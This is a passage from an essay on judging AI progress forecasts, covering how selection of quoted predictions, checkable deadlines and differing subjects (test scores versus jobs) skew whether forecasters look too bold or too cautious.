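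The people who get quoted are rarely typical. Suppose 100 people predict when AI will pass some exam, and it passes after 18 months. Their median prediction in a survey was three years, so the group was too cautious. But if newspapers printed only the five predictions of six months or less, anyone who grades the printed predictions will find that every forecaster was too bold.

jessicata's collection includes some sober predictions, such as Matthew Barnett's that US economic growth will not exceed 15% in any year up to 2029. But few people would bother to repeat that. They are much more likely to remember the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, who said in 2025 that by the next year AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. LEAP's experts, as Murphy and colleagues found, mostly expect far less than the heads of AI laboratories do. AI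 could easily progress at a speed between the two, and then the panel would have been too slow and the headlines too fast.

Deadlines widen the difference. Bold short-term claims are among the first that a reviewer can mark false, because a claim that something will happen within six months can be checked after six months. However, the panel forecasts that can be judged early are mostly those that were too low.

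The tallies also cover different subjects. Most of the panel forecasts that proved too low were about test scores, while several of the best-known failures were about work, such as Hinton's advice on radiologists and Altman's prediction about agents in the workforce. The superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares capabilities to a battery that charges and then discharges more slowly. He expects the technology he is discussing to be used almost everywhere eventually, but thinks city-by-city rules will keep its share below 7% in 2027. Someone who thinks this way could forecast far too low on FrontierMath and still be right about unemployment, as Todd was.

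Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support him, except that AI companies' revenue grew faster than either group expected.
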